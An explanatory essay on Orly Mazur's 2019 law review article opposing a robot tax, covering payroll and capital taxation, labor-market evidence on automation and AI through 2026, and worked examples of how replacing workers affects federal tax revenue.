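# Orly Mazur's "Taxing the Robots" (2019): automation, the labor tax base and the tax treatment of machines

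## What Mazur's article argues

*Taxing the Robots*, by Orly Mazur, discusses how tax systems should respond as machines take over work people used to do. Mazur teaches tax law at Southern Methodist University. The *Pepperdine Law Review* published her article in 2019, after politicians, scholars and Bill Gates had called for a robot tax, meaning a tax aimed specifically at robots or other automation, or at firms that replace workers with them.

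Despite her article's title, Mazur opposes a robot tax. She thinks the concerns behind it, about jobs, wages, equality and government revenue, may be valid, but that the tax is the wrong way to address them. She argues that the problem is a tax system that taxed labor too heavily and capital too lightly well before robots arrived, and she wants lawmakers to correct this for all kinds of capital.

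Mazur restated the argument in November 2022 on Tax Notes' podcast *I, Taxpayer* and has kept working on the subject. In 2025 she was a guest on *Taxation of Robots*, an episode of Cross Border Tax Radio that points listeners to a further paper, *Policy Options to Address the "Robot Threat"*.

### The tax concepts, with an example

Labor income is what people earn by working, chiefly wages and salaries. Capital income is what people or firms earn by owning things, such as profits, interest, dividends and gains on assets. A tax base is the total income, spending or property to which a tax applies. The US income tax base includes both labor and capital income. The payroll tax base consists of wages and the earnings of the self-employed. The payroll tax funds Social Security (public pensions and disability benefits) and Medicare (health insurance, mainly for people over 65).

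Employer and employee each pay a payroll tax of 7.65% of the wage, made up of 6.2% for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare. The Social Security part applies only to wages up to a yearly ceiling, which was $132,900 in 2019 according to Daniel Hemel's *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2020), an essay that disputes much of Mazur's argument.

Suppose a firm can fill a job in one of two ways. It can hire a worker for $50,000 a year, or it can buy a machine for $260,000 that lasts five years, which works out at $52,000 a year if we ignore interest and repairs. In a world without taxes the worker is cheaper by $2,000. Now add the employer's half of the payroll tax, $3,825. The worker costs the firm $53,825, the machine still costs $52,000, and the firm buys the machine. This is over-automation: using a machine where a worker would be cheaper if there were no taxes. (The example assumes that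 the wage stays at $50,000 whatever the tax. Many economists think employers recover their half by paying workers less, in which case the machine's edge disappears.)

A firm pays corporate income tax on its profit after costs, and it deducts wages in the year it pays them. The traditional method for a machine is depreciation, which spreads the deduction over several years, in this example $52,000 a year for five years. Expensing means deducting the whole $260,000 in the year of purchase, and "100% bonus depreciation" is one form of it. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, both methods save the firm $54,600 in total. Expensing is worth more because the firm saves the full amount in the first year instead of $10,920 a year, and money now is worth more than money later. The December 2017 tax law, which was recent when Mazur wrote, let firms expense most new equipment.

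Rules like these can make the rate an investor pays very different from the rate in the statute. The effective tax rate is the share of income from work or an investment that goes to tax after deductions and credits. An investment that earns $100 and leaves its owner $90 after tax has an effective tax rate of 10%, regardless of the statutory rate.

### The diagnosis

Machines have long been used on assembly lines and at grocery checkouts, but Mazur told Tax Notes in 2022 that they had also entered jobs once held by college-educated people, such as lawyers, doctors and journalists. This change affects tax revenue as well as the workers themselves, because a well-paid professional pays far more tax than a checkout clerk.

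Mazur's argument relies on the claim that robots will significantly disrupt the labor market in the short term, which she thinks everyone accepts. It does not depend on mass unemployment. In the same interview, she contrasted forecasts that robots would displace 47% of US jobs with studies that find no overall loss, and said that nobody can know which is right.

Disruption of the labor market reduces tax revenue and raises public spending. A worker who loses a $50,000 job stops paying tax on that wage and may need unemployment benefits, retraining or an earlier pension. Kisska-Schulze and Davis-Nozemack (2020) point out in *Humans vs. Robots* that payroll taxes finance the programs that displaced workers turn to, so the same layoff cuts a program's income and raises its costs.

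The machine does not replace the lost tax revenue, because nobody pays payroll tax on its work. In the example above, the government loses $7,650 in combined employer and employee payroll tax, plus the worker's income tax. The firm's yearly profit rises by $1,825, on which it owes about $383 in corporate tax. The government also taxes the machine maker's profits and its employees' wages, so the total offset is more than $383. Mazur still expects an overall loss, which she discusses on pages 290 to 295.

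The closest equivalent to a payroll tax on capital income is a 3.8% surtax on the investment income of people with high incomes. It starts at $200,000 for a single person, and people below the threshold pay no such tax on their capital income. In *Taxation on Automation*, a student poster that summarizes Mazur's article, Hung cites this gap as one reason to rethink how the country pays for its welfare programs.

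Mazur also argues that the tax system, besides being harmed by automation, causes some of it. US law, she writes, "undertaxes capital income and overtaxes labor income", and by favoring capital it "encourages the non-optimal use of robots". She describes two mechanisms. The employer's half of the payroll tax raises the cost of employing people but not the cost of using machines, and tax incentives for buying capital assets will, she expects, produce "an overinvestment in automation".

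If both operate as she describes, taxes push firms to automate jobs that people would have done more cheaply, which shrinks the payroll tax base. A government that responded by raising the payroll tax rate would push firms to automate even more. The firm in the example gains $1,825 a year from a choice that wastes $2,000 of resources, and the treasury loses several times that.

Automation increases inequality because workers who compete with machines get lower wages or none, while the gains go to other people. Those gains may go to highly skilled workers whose work machines complement, or to the owners of the robots, who Hung notes are a still smaller group. If they go to the owners, the labor share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, falls. A tax system that taxes capital income lightly then collects relatively little from the people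 who are gaining most, just when more people need support.

Mazur argues that robots "merely exacerbate the issues already caused by a tax system" that favors capital over labor. The payroll tax raised the cost of hiring long before people worried about AI replacing lawyers, and it would continue to do so if progress in AI stopped. Her argument therefore depends less on forecasts of job losses. If automation destroys few jobs on balance, the tax preference for capital is still wasteful, though less urgent to fix.

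Mazur's argument is more vulnerable on tax. If the tax system does not favor machines over workers, it does not cause excessive automation, and Mazur loses her main reason for thinking that rebalancing it would solve the problem. Displaced workers and lost revenue would still be concerns, but they might call for quite different remedies.

### Why she rejects a robot tax

A robot tax needs a definition of a robot, and Mazur doubts that anyone can write a good one. The definition would have to settle whether software counts or only physical machines. The European Union's definition, as Hung summarizes it, required sensors or data exchange, an ability to learn, a physical body and behavior that adapts to the surroundings. That excludes a program that replaces an office clerk but includes machines that make workers more productive. Shu-Yi Oei, a law professor at Boston College, gave the lawyer's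 view in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Robot Tax Debate Heats Up* (2020): "I'm sure I can come up with a robot that isn't a robot".

Another question is what to tax, since a robot isn't paid a salary. A government could impute one based on what a person would have earned for the same work, but machines tend to take over tasks before whole jobs, and some do things no person ever did. It could tax the income that automation generates, if it could separate that from the rest of a firm's income. Or it could tax firms with high sales per employee, but that comes close to taxing productivity itself.

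Mazur argues that firms could avoid even a well-drafted robot tax. Much automation is software on remote servers, which a firm can move to a country without the tax, and investment and jobs may follow. Her other main objection is that the tax would discourage innovation. By making robots more expensive, it gives firms less reason to develop and buy them, and so sacrifices some of the growth that could pay for helping displaced workers. She also questions why the law should single out robots when plenty of other equipment displaces people. She writes that a robot tax is "essentially a tax on the capital employed by the business", and if capital is the proper target, taxing one loosely defined part of it is arbitrary.

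Mazur would instead tax income from capital and labor more equally, by lowering the payroll tax on wages and cutting back the tax preferences for capital income. She would also increase spending on training and the safety net, because she does not think tax policy can solve the problem alone.

Mazur's objections about innovation and mobility also apply in part to her own remedy. A higher tax on all capital income makes robots less profitable to own, and other kinds of capital can move abroad too. In *The Robot Tax Debate Heats Up*, she argues that broader taxes on corporations and investment income would still reach the firms that gain from automation, but would discourage innovation less directly and give firms less reason to leave the country. In 2022 she added that countries should coordinate on taxing digital business, so that income from robots is taxed somewhere. This is plausible,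 but it depends on international agreement, and she had counted the difficulty of reaching one against the robot tax. Her points about definition and measurement are stronger, since a tax on all profits does not require officials to decide whether a machine is a robot.

### Others who share the diagnosis

Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018), in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, start from almost the same premises as Mazur but favor taxing automation. They argue that firms that automate avoid wage taxes and claim accelerated depreciation, so they sometimes choose a machine when they would otherwise have chosen a person, and the government loses revenue each time. They write that "robots are not good taxpayers" and want a system that is at least neutral between robot and human workers and does not let automation reduce revenue.

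They offer a menu of ways to get there:

- refuse firms the corporate tax deductions for automated workers
- levy an "automation tax" that mirrors existing unemployment schemes
- grant offsetting tax preferences for human workers
- make corporations pay a version of the self-employment tax
- raise the corporate tax rate

Mazur's idea of parity is close to neutrality between robots and people, and the last item on the list is not a robot tax. The dispute is over the first two, which require the tax authorities to identify the machine. Under the automation tax, employers would pay for layoffs to the extent that the Treasury traced them to automation. Hemel imagines two bars. One replaces a bartender with a robotic martini maker and owes the tax. The other opens with robots, never lays anyone off, and owes nothing. The tax would then penalize the bar that still employs people. This serious defect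 supports Mazur's doubts about design, even though Hemel rejects much of her diagnosis.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, brought the robot tax to its largest audience. In February 2017 the European Parliament rejected a proposal to tax robot owners and use the money to support displaced workers. Abbott and Bogenschneider write that Gates endorsed the idea the next day. He said that if people think a robot's arrival does net harm, governments "ought to be willing to raise the tax level and even slow down" its adoption. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the argument "profoundly misguided". *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), a rebuttal from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, quotes Gates's statement.

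That August, South Korea announced what the press called the world's first robot tax. Korean firms could at the time deduct 3 to 7% of their spending on automation equipment from their corporate tax, and the reform would lower that rate by up to two percentage points. Reducing a tax break for capital is closer to Mazur's approach than to Gates's, although the reform still singles out automation.

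Gates returned to the subject in August 2026 in a long essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. This time he also argued that because an employer pays payroll tax on a new hire but can usually write off a robot at once, "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). He proposed taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count to measure use of their models. In an interview that aired on September 29, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that governments could define a unit of labor and treat it similarly whether a person or a machine delivers it. According to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026), that means the same payroll tax for both.

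In the earlier example, the worker earns $50,000 and the machine costs $52,000. The employer's half of the payroll tax raises the worker's cost to $53,825. Gates would add a charge of, say, $3,825 to the machine, raising its cost to $55,825. Mazur has suggested, as one option, dropping the employer's half of the payroll tax, which would bring the worker's cost back to $50,000. The firm hires the worker under either proposal. But Gates's keeps the payroll tax revenue and makes production more expensive, while Mazur's makes hiring cheaper and reduces funding for Social Security and Medicare. She acknowledges this and says the government would need new revenue in any case. Gates's proposal also requires measuring the machine's units of labor to impute a wage, which she considers unworkable.

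Mazur and Gates also disagree about efficiency. Mazur objects to both over-automation and a robot tax as wasteful, since the tax could keep people in jobs that machines do better. Gates writes that, with so much innovation coming, society can accept "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". Tax expertise can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much work is worth to people beyond the wage.

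Like Gates, Senator Bernie Sanders supports a robot tax. In October 2025 he proposed one on large companies that replace workers with machines, with the revenue going to workers who lose out.

Other writers have raised similar objections. Kisska-Schulze and Davis-Nozemack argue that a robot tax "masks the underlying tension" between the tax rules for innovation and those for employment. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, a reply to Gates's essay, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) agrees that AI is eroding the tax base behind the safety net but thinks two of Gates's three fixes would fail. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, treats the two remedies as separate choices, listing "robot tax" as option 26 and "labor-capital tax parity" as option 27.

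## Whether automation displaces workers and widens inequality

Besides the forecast about 47% of US jobs, Mazur cited a forecast in her 2022 interview with Tax Notes that machines could take over up to 30% of the hours people work worldwide by 2030. People often wrongly quote both as forecasts of unemployment.

The 47% comes from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgments, using official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each job needs, and applied it to 702 occupations. Occupations that scored above 70% counted as high risk, and 47% of US workers were in them. The figure therefore measures how many people work in occupations that computers might be able to take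 over, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many employers would find the switch worth the cost, or how many new jobs would appear. Mazur's paraphrase, that 47% of jobs "will be displaced", overstates their finding.

The 30% figure is the upper end of a range that the McKinsey Global Institute published in 2017. McKinsey broke jobs into activities, estimated which of them existing technology could perform, and modeled how fast firms would adopt it. The estimate was close to zero with the slowest adoption and about 15% at the midpoint. Automating hours also doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs. If software takes over 30% of an accountant's hours, the firm may cut staff, or its accountants may take on more clients.

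Mazur did not rely on either number. She noted that the most automated countries have mostly had low unemployment, and that estimates vary widely by study, industry and country. Even ITIF, which calls the forecasts speculation, comes close to conceding her claim about short-term disruption. It expects more workers to lose their jobs to technology than before, but denies that more turnover means more unemployment.

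### What robots have done to employment

ITIF mainly argues that the forecasts leave out what happens to the money a robot saves. A firm that cuts its costs lowers prices, raises wages or earns more profit, and somebody spends or invests the savings, which creates jobs elsewhere. ITIF finds that employment grew as fast as the labor force from 1850 to 2015, despite the tractor, the automatic elevator and the automatic telephone switch. It also cites a German study that found no effect of industrial robots on total employment in the most affected local labor markets between 1994 and 2014, and a study of 17 countries in which robots raised wages without significantly changing total hours worked.

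This is good evidence against the idea that automation must lead to permanent mass unemployment. It is much weaker evidence about the short-term disruption Mazur discusses, since a bad decade for one region barely shows in a 165-year average. It also applies to the future only if machines leave people enough to do. In 2019 ITIF dismissed an economic model in which robots can do every job, saying even enthusiasts would find it unrealistic. By then, OpenAI had already stated in its charter that it aimed to build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

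The economist Robert Seamans, by contrast, concludes in Brookings' *Tax not the robots* that a tax on robot adopters could slow job growth. He cites studies from Canada, France and Spain, all of which found that firms added workers after adopting robots. In Canada, most of the extra jobs went to low-skilled workers. In Japanese nursing homes, robots that lift patients reduced staff turnover.

Robots can increase employment at the firms that adopt them while reducing it across the industry. Suppose two firms employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 80. A study of adopters alone would report a 10% rise in employment, although the industry has lost 10 of its 200 jobs. Whether the whole economy has lost those jobs depends on what customers do with the money they save, which the two firms' payrolls don't show.

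Seamans also reports that firms without robots shrank, and that in some cases their losses outweighed the adopters' gains. In the French study by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, only 598 of 55,390 manufacturers adopted robots. Those firms grew, but the net effect on employment in their industries was negative. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Robots and Jobs* that one more robot per thousand US workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Seamans's claim that there is "no evidence that robots are directly substituting for human labor" is hard to reconcile with the losses he describes. Adopters' growth may also partly reflect selection, because firms that are already doing well are more likely to buy robots.

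ITIF objects that regional studies are misleading, because a manufacturing region will naturally add jobs more slowly as its factories become more productive, while other places gain. This is a fair point about total national employment, but gains elsewhere do little for a welder whose new job would be in another state and another trade.

The evidence on robots supports Mazur's modest claim rather than the dramatic forecasts. It also suggests that many of the people who lose out never worked for the firm that automated, so a robot tax based on that firm's layoffs would miss them.

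### AI and employment in 2025 and 2026

Robots mostly took over physical work in factories, so these studies may be a poor guide to the effects of AI that writes software and answers customers. The most worrying evidence so far concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, a large US payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They compared occupations more and less exposed to AI, controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

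Young software developers were among the worst hit, with employment down nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. Frey and Osborne had put the chance that application developers' jobs would be automated at only about 4%, so the older forecasts may have been wrong about which workers are at risk as well as how many.

The controls rule out the explanation that exposed workers happened to work for struggling firms. They cannot fully rule out causes specific to exposed jobs, such as a correction after the technology hiring boom of 2021, although the result held when the researchers left out technology firms. Payroll records also don't show whether the missing young workers were unemployed, in college or in another line of work.

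Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that large language models had almost no effect on workers' pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, linked the answers to official records, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either outcome. The estimates are unusually precise, but the records end in 2024, and an average across people who already have jobs can miss a fall in the hiring of beginners.

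*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings, tracked how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the trend had begun before ChatGPT, so the researchers found no discernible disruption. Their method would detect a wave of office workers moving into other trades, but it would probably miss a firm that keeps its experienced programmers and stops hiring new ones.

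These results are compatible, because workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs are a small part of any workforce. None of the three studies covers the period after 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said on November 12, 2026, that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, and even some evidence that AI was adding jobs (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). He also saw signs that AI was replacing labor in some sectors, "especially for younger, less-experienced workers". A speech is weaker evidence than a study, but Barr's summary fits the 2025 findings well.

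The latest official figures are harder to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* attributes the loss to high interest rates and inflation. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) also lists a revision that cut September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000. Yet unemployment was only 4.0%, and new unemployment claims had dropped to their lowest in decades, as International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) notes.

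When employers lay off few workers but also hire few, newcomers have trouble finding jobs. AI that does beginners' work could produce this pattern, but so could employers' worries about interest rates. National totals can't show which is the cause, but they do show that there was no mass unemployment as of November 2026.

### Wages, the labor share and who owns the capital

Automation can make many workers poorer without reducing the number of jobs. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Years later, these workers still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have. The layoffs had many causes besides automation, but the finding shows that displaced workers can suffer large, lasting losses that employment totals don't measure.

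ITIF denies that automation widens inequality. It attributes the rise in US inequality to a growing pay gap between a small number of very high earners and others in the same occupations. It accepts that low-paid work is easier to automate, and cites a White House estimate that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4% of those paying over $40. It concludes that as bad jobs disappear, a larger share of the remaining jobs will be good ones.

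That works only if the people who lose the bad jobs can get the good ones. ITIF replies that many low-paid workers are overqualified, but it also cites an estimate that 44% of American workers without a high school degree hold highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of those with a bachelor's degree. So the people most at risk are the least likely to qualify for better jobs. Later research is also evidence against ITIF's view. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), by Acemoglu and Restrepo, attributes 50 to 70% of the change in the US wage structure since 1980 to falling relative wages among groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries.

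The division of income between workers and owners is a separate matter. The latest official labor share is 52.8%, a record low (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). This series covers the output of nonfarm businesses and starts in 1947 (Nordqvist 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). According to Reuters, the share stayed between roughly 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. A broader measure, employee compensation as a share of all income earned in the US economy, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year that this measure is below half since records began in 1929.

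ITIF argued in 2019 that the apparent decline in labor's share of income was largely a result of how income is measured. Total income includes depreciation (about 16%) and business taxes (about 7%), which nobody can take home. Without them, labor received about 70% of income in 2017, compared with 69% in 1949. The share that labor had lost since the 1990s went mostly to housing rents and hardly at all to profits.

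The new figures weaken this argument, which was reasonable at the time. If depreciation and business taxes still account for 23% of total income, then 49.6% of the total is about 64% of what remains, well below the 1949 level, though the true figure may be somewhat higher if depreciation has grown. Housing is also no longer the obvious explanation, since corporate profits have reached a record share of income.

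This doesn't prove that AI or robots reduced labor's share. The decline began long before firms used modern AI, and weaker competition or weaker unions could also have caused it. Pay can also rise while labor's share falls. In the year to November 2026, average hourly earnings rose 3.0% before inflation, but profits grew faster.

A shift from wages to profits would matter less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of US households own close to nine-tenths of the corporate shares and mutual funds that households hold directly. Many other people own some shares through pensions, but not nearly enough to replace a salary.

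These owners' share of the gains from automation depends on competition. ITIF argued that firms can keep most of their savings as profit only where competition is weak, and it expected competition to stay strong. Barr treats this as an open question. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, small businesses and consumers will share the gains, but if a handful of companies dominate, their owners will take most of them. Record profits are evidence against ITIF's optimism, although a few years of high profits don't settle the question.

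### A model of gains and losses

Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, ask who would gain from better automation and which taxes would spread the gains. They model the US economy with three groups. Capitalists are 1% of the population, do no work and own all the capital. Skilled workers are 45% of the workforce and unskilled workers are the rest, and neither group saves. In the model, machines replace unskilled workers fairly easily and make skilled workers more productive.

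In the July 2026 version, capitalists and skilled workers gain and unskilled workers lose when automation becomes 50% more productive. Nakatani and Miyamoto then change one tax at a time, pay any extra revenue to unskilled workers, and look for the rate that gives the highest average welfare. They express each change in welfare as the percentage change in consumption that people would value equally.

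| Tax | Current rate in the model | Best rate | Average welfare gain | Who gains from the change | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | 2.2% | 3.6% | 0.01% | Unskilled workers | Capitalists, skilled workers |
| Robots | 0% | 0% | None | No change | No change |
| Unskilled wages | 18.4% | 14.3% | 0.27% | Capitalists, skilled workers | Unskilled workers |
| Consumption | 5.5% | 66.8% | 9.19% | Unskilled workers | Capitalists, skilled workers |

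A best tax rate of zero on robots supports Mazur's opposition to a robot tax. A small tax would help unskilled workers, but it would discourage investment, and the other groups would lose more than unskilled workers gained. The best rate rises to 1% if automation becomes 200% more productive, and toward 10% if machines become near-perfect substitutes for unskilled workers.

The other rows give less support to her remedies. A higher tax on capital income achieves almost nothing on average. Lower taxes on unskilled wages hurt the workers they seem meant to help, because these workers work longer hours and lose nearly all of the small extra payment that only they receive in the model, though they keep the larger payment that everyone receives. The large gain from a consumption tax comes with a 20.5% fall in output, and Nakatani and Miyamoto warn against reading the 66.8% as a recommendation.

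Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. The model cannot be used to study unemployment because it assumes that everyone who wants work at the going wage has a job. It compares the economy before the change with the economy long afterwards, which leaves out the short-term disruption that worries Mazur most. It also assumes that only unskilled workers face displacement, while the evidence from 2025 points to young people in skilled occupations. Its average treats a 1% gain for a skilled worker as fully offsetting a 1% loss for an unskilled one, so it gives no extra weight to the people who have least.

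The policy rankings are also not robust. In an earlier version of the paper, the baseline result for the consumption tax was the opposite, with average welfare rising when the government cut the tax. In both versions, unskilled workers lose from automation and the other two groups gain, but this result depends a good deal on the assumption that machines replace only unskilled workers.

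## Whether replacing workers reduces tax revenue

Mazur expects automation to reduce federal revenue because so much of it comes from taxes on people's earnings. In the first ten months of fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the individual income tax raised $2.37 trillion, or 53% of federal revenue, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Social insurance receipts, nearly all of them payroll tax, came to $1.52 trillion (34%), and corporate income tax to $293 billion (7%). The Treasury's figures for all of fiscal 2025 put the shares at 51%, 33% and 9%. The split between income and payroll tax is provisional, because employers pay both together and the Treasury initially estimates how much belongs to each. In 2024 it reclassified $34 billion from one tax to the other, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025).

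The individual income tax raises 53% of federal revenue and payroll taxes raise 34%, but not all of that 87% comes from labor, because the individual income tax also falls on capital income. Hemel reports that in 2016 individual taxpayers declared roughly $100 billion in taxable interest, $250 billion in dividends and more than $630 billion in net capital gains. Owners of partnerships and many other businesses also pay individual income tax on their profits. Taxes on labor income therefore raise more than 34% of federal revenue and less than 87%. If a quarter of the individual income tax fell on capital income, for instance, the figure would be about 74%. Labor would still be the main source, but a fall in wages would not threaten all the revenue from the two taxes.

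### A worked example

Suppose a firm replaces a worker paid $50,000 with a machine that costs $30,000 a year and does the same work. The worker is single and has no children or other income. At 2026 tax rates, employer and employee together paid $7,650 in payroll tax, and the worker paid $3,820 in federal income tax. The income tax was zero on the first $16,100, 10% on the next $12,400 and 12% on the remaining $21,500. If the worker earns nothing afterward, the government loses $11,470 a year.

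The firm used to spend $53,825 on the job, including its half of the payroll tax. Its profit therefore rises by $23,825, which adds $5,003 to its corporate tax at the 21% rate. The government still collects $6,467 less than before. Shareholders may owe some tax if the firm pays out the rest as dividends, but probably not much. Hemel cites an estimate that taxable accounts held less than a quarter of US corporate stock in 2015, and taxing a quarter of the payout even at the top dividend rate of 23.8% would raise only about $1,120.

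The remaining $30,000 goes to the people who make the machine. The government breaks even if it collects about 22 cents in additional tax on each of those dollars. The table leaves out dividends and state taxes and, for simplicity, treats the whole sum as going to one group.

| Who receives the $30,000 | What happens to the worker | New tax from the makers | Tax on the worker's new job | Net change in revenue |
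|---|---|---|---|---|
| US engineers in the top tax bracket, as extra pay | No new job | $12,066 | $0 | +$5,599 |
| The same engineers, who would have earned as much elsewhere | No new job | $0 | $0 | −$6,467 |
| A US company, as fully taxed profit | No new job | $6,300 | $0 | −$167 |
| Foreign makers | No new job | $0 | $0 | −$6,467 |
| Foreign makers | New job at $37,500 | $0 | $8,058 | +$1,591 |

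The government can gain even if the engineers aren't in the top bracket, since one who already earns $150,000 would pay about 37% of any extra income in tax. But whether they earn anything extra matters more. Good engineers rarely lack work, and if they would otherwise have designed something else for the same pay, the government would have taxed that pay anyway. If the machine is imported, other countries tax its makers, and the US collects at most a tariff.

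A new job changes the result just as much. The worker in the last row takes a 25% pay cut, about the long-term loss in the Pennsylvania study of mass layoffs, and tax revenue still rises. But if the worker first spends a year unemployed, the government needs about four years of those gains to recover the lost tax, not counting unemployment benefits. The revenue forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly displaced workers find jobs.

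The effect on revenue also depends on how much the replaced workers earned. Federal taxes take 21.3% of what the firm spends on the $50,000 worker, almost the same as the corporate tax rate, so the government loses almost no revenue when that money becomes fully taxed profit instead. For a professional earning $150,000, the same taxes take about 29.5%, so the government loses more. This supports Mazur's concern about machines doing the work of lawyers and doctors.

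Profit often isn't fully taxed, though. Corporate tax receipts fell by 24% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *CBO estimates FY 2026 budget deficit hits $1.4 trillion* (2026), although profits have reached a record share of income. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026) links an earlier part of this fall to the larger deductions for investment in the 2025 tax law. The government will recover some of the revenue later, because a firm that deducts a machine now can't deduct it again. For now, however, a shift from wages to profits brings in less than the 21% in the example. And if competition forces the firm to cut its prices, its profit may not rise. Its customers keep the savings, and the US has no general federal sales tax to collect a share when they spend them.

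### Hemel's case against a revenue loss

Hemel finds little support for the claim that automation will erode the tax base. His main argument, which resembles the first row of the table, is that metal and plastic make up little of a robot's cost and most of its value comes from the work of engineers and other skilled people. A bar that buys robot bartenders is in effect replacing its staff with other workers, who may work in Silicon Valley.

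When automation shifts income from bartenders to engineers, inequality gets worse but tax revenue should rise, because higher-paid workers usually face higher tax rates. Hemel calculates that the federal tax on an extra dollar of labor cost starts at about 7% for the lowest-paid childless workers and reaches about 40% for the highest-paid. For the lowest-paid parents of two children, it is minus 26%, because a tax credit for low earners outweighs the payroll tax. He adds that robots that cook and do laundry would turn untaxed housework into taxable sales, and that fewer jobs would depend on tips, which people often fail to report.

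The argument is right about the direction of the tax rates, but it covers only part of the money the firm spent on the worker. A firm usually buys a machine because it is cheaper than the worker, so the machine's makers receive less than the worker cost. In the example, they receive $30,000 of the $53,825. The rest becomes profit or lower prices, and the progressive rates on wages don't apply to it.

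The idea that a robot embodies its makers' labor is also less convincing for software. Many firms can use the same program at once, and Korinek (2020), in *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI*, points out that supplying one more copy costs almost nothing. The early sales may pay for the engineers' work. Once those costs are covered, most of the money from later sales goes to the owners. (AI services do have substantial running costs, but these are largely for computers and electricity.)

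Hemel makes an exception for founders. Jeff Bezos received Amazon shares when they were nearly worthless, and the growth in their value is largely a reward for his work. He owes no tax on the gain until he sells. He can borrow against the shares to pay his living expenses, and if he keeps them until he dies, his heirs can sell them without paying income tax on that gain. If the $30,000 in the example becomes a founder's gain, the government may collect only the corporate tax, as in the table's third row, or less if the company has large deductions.

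He replies that most people who build automation at large technology companies are employees with ordinary salaries. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how much of the money from automation goes to salaries and how much to shareholders. He doesn't estimate this split, which could determine whether tax revenue rises or falls.

His point about Social Security is stronger. Of the $7,650 in lost payroll tax, $6,200 would have gone to Social Security. Engineers in the top bracket already earn more than the ceiling, so they owe no additional Social Security tax on the extra $30,000. The program loses the full $6,200 even though the government as a whole gains $5,599. Hemel considers this little more than an accounting issue, since Congress could transfer money to the program from general funds, though that might be politically difficult. He also notes that, up to a point, people who pay in more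 receive larger pensions, so smaller pensions later will usually offset part of the loss.

This addresses the worry that a shift from payroll tax to income tax would by itself ruin Social Security, but it doesn't help if total revenue falls. The general fund has no spare money either, since the federal deficit for fiscal 2026 was $1.99 trillion (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026).

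### If labor income collapses

Hemel's argument assumes that well-paid people will still be building the machines. Korinek considers a world in which even the most educated workers can't produce enough to pay for their food, shelter and medicine. As that world approaches, he writes, "as the need for taxation rises, the ease of taxation declines". Taxing wages that barely keep people alive would push them below subsistence unless the government gave the money back, and then the tax would raise no net revenue.

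But technological progress increases total income, so other people must gain more than workers lose. Korinek would tax those winners, such as landowners and firms with monopoly power, and would also tax pollution. He would tax a robot's design and software, which can earn their owners far more than they cost to create. He would leave the physical machine untaxed because taxing it discourages useful investment. Officials would have to separate the design's value from the hardware's, which is as hard as some of the measurement problems Mazur raises against a robot tax.

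*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) models labor tax revenue using capital's share of output, α. Labor receives the remaining 1 − α, so a tax on labor income at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of output. A 30% tax on labor raises 18% of output if capital receives 40%, but only 3% if capital receives 90%. In the second case, even a 100% tax could not raise more than 10%. The most that any labor tax can raise approaches zero as capital's share approaches one.

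Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes at that stage. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages plus a tax on the wealth people already have, so people who live off capital still pay it. In a later stage they imagine, autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and use much of it themselves, leaving less human consumption to tax. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate for this tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%.

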